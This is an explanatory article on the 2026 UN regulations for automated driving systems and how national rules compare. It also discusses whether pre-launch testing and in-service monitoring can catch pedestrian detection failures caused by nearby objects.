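The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated cars in June 2026, in two versions. The first is a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, voted for it on June 24 and none voted against it, according to the record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on July 30, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object.

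According to GlobalAutoRegs, the global technical regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the car virtually, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on the cars after launch. In a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on these duties than on fixed tests with a pass mark. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to apply it and favours no single method.

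The summaries and session reports mention no requirement to test whether one object affects the detection of another. An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but those don't cover how nearby objects affect detection. The general duties still apply, because the safety case must show that the car can perform the entire driving task, which includes detecting a pedestrian when there is a van across the road.

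Whether an assessor tests for context-induced detection failures may depend on what the manufacturer writes in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission proposal of April 2026 would let assessors use the claims in the safety case when choosing their own test scenarios. If the safety case made an explicit claim about unrelated objects, assessors could then test it. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a June amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. For matched pairs, those limitations would include unrealistic edges, shadows and LiDAR points around the added object.

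National rules are at different stages:

- **EU.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets out procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from March 2026.
- **UK.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
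- **US.** Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them before sale. A paper from NHTSA for a UN working group's October 2026 session, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists, proposes possible chapters on safety cases, testing and data monitoring.
- **China.** At a UN session in January 2026, China's representative said that its national regulation builds on the draft UN text and adds more detailed provisions, as GlobalAutoRegs records.

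CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that the new UN framework does not cover driver-assistance systems. Under separate UN rules for systems that help with steering and speed, the driver is expected to stay in control at all times because such a system cannot handle every situation. If a van makes one of these systems miss a pedestrian, it is therefore up to the driver to notice her.

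### Whether testing before launch can be enough

The case for relying on tests is that they are safe and repeatable and can identify the cause of a failure. The developer can rerun the same 30,000 pairs overnight after retraining the detector, whereas hours driven with the old version provide little evidence about the new one. If the car drives only in a small, well-mapped area, testers may also be able to list most of what it will encounter.

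The objection is that a test can include only what someone thought of or recorded. A developer who thinks of market stalls and carnival floats can easily add them, but the representativeness claim also covers objects nobody has thought of. Operating the cars provides evidence about those objects, and from far more encounters than matched pairs could practically provide. Ten taxis that each pass 200 pedestrians an hour for ten hours a day would pass 600,000 in 30 days, 20 times the number of pairs in the sample argument. Many of those encounters would take place on the same streets, so they would not be independent either.

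Most context-induced misses would leave no obvious trace in that month of driving. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a British proposal for supervising automated vehicles in use, relies mainly on identifying unsafe events and collecting data about them. If a taxi fails to detect the woman for a second while she waits at the kerb, it drives past her without incident and there is no event to report. At the limit of 1 in 10,000, this would happen about 60 times in the month, and crash reports would almost certainly not show any of these misses.

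Developers would have to look for these misses deliberately. When the car detects someone late, software can check the stored images to see whether the person was already visible. An engineer can then rerun the detector on the images with the van removed, as in a crash investigation. This doesn't find people the car never detected. To find them, the developer needs to run a slower, more accurate detector on a random sample of recordings or have people label the sample by hand.

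The UN rules require testing and a safety case before launch and monitoring afterwards, so they combine both kinds of evidence. The details are unsettled. A European Commission paper of October 2, 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes the suitability of safety cases for testing and the generation of evidence among the items that need further work. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

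Unlike testing, gathering evidence from operation also exposes pedestrians to risk without their consent. A small first fleet limits the harm. If the top claim of the sample argument is true, ten taxis driving a combined 100 hours a day would cause at most one such crash in 10,000 days. If the claim is wrong by a factor of 1,000, they could cause one every ten days, and a fleet of 1,000 taxis could cause ten a day.
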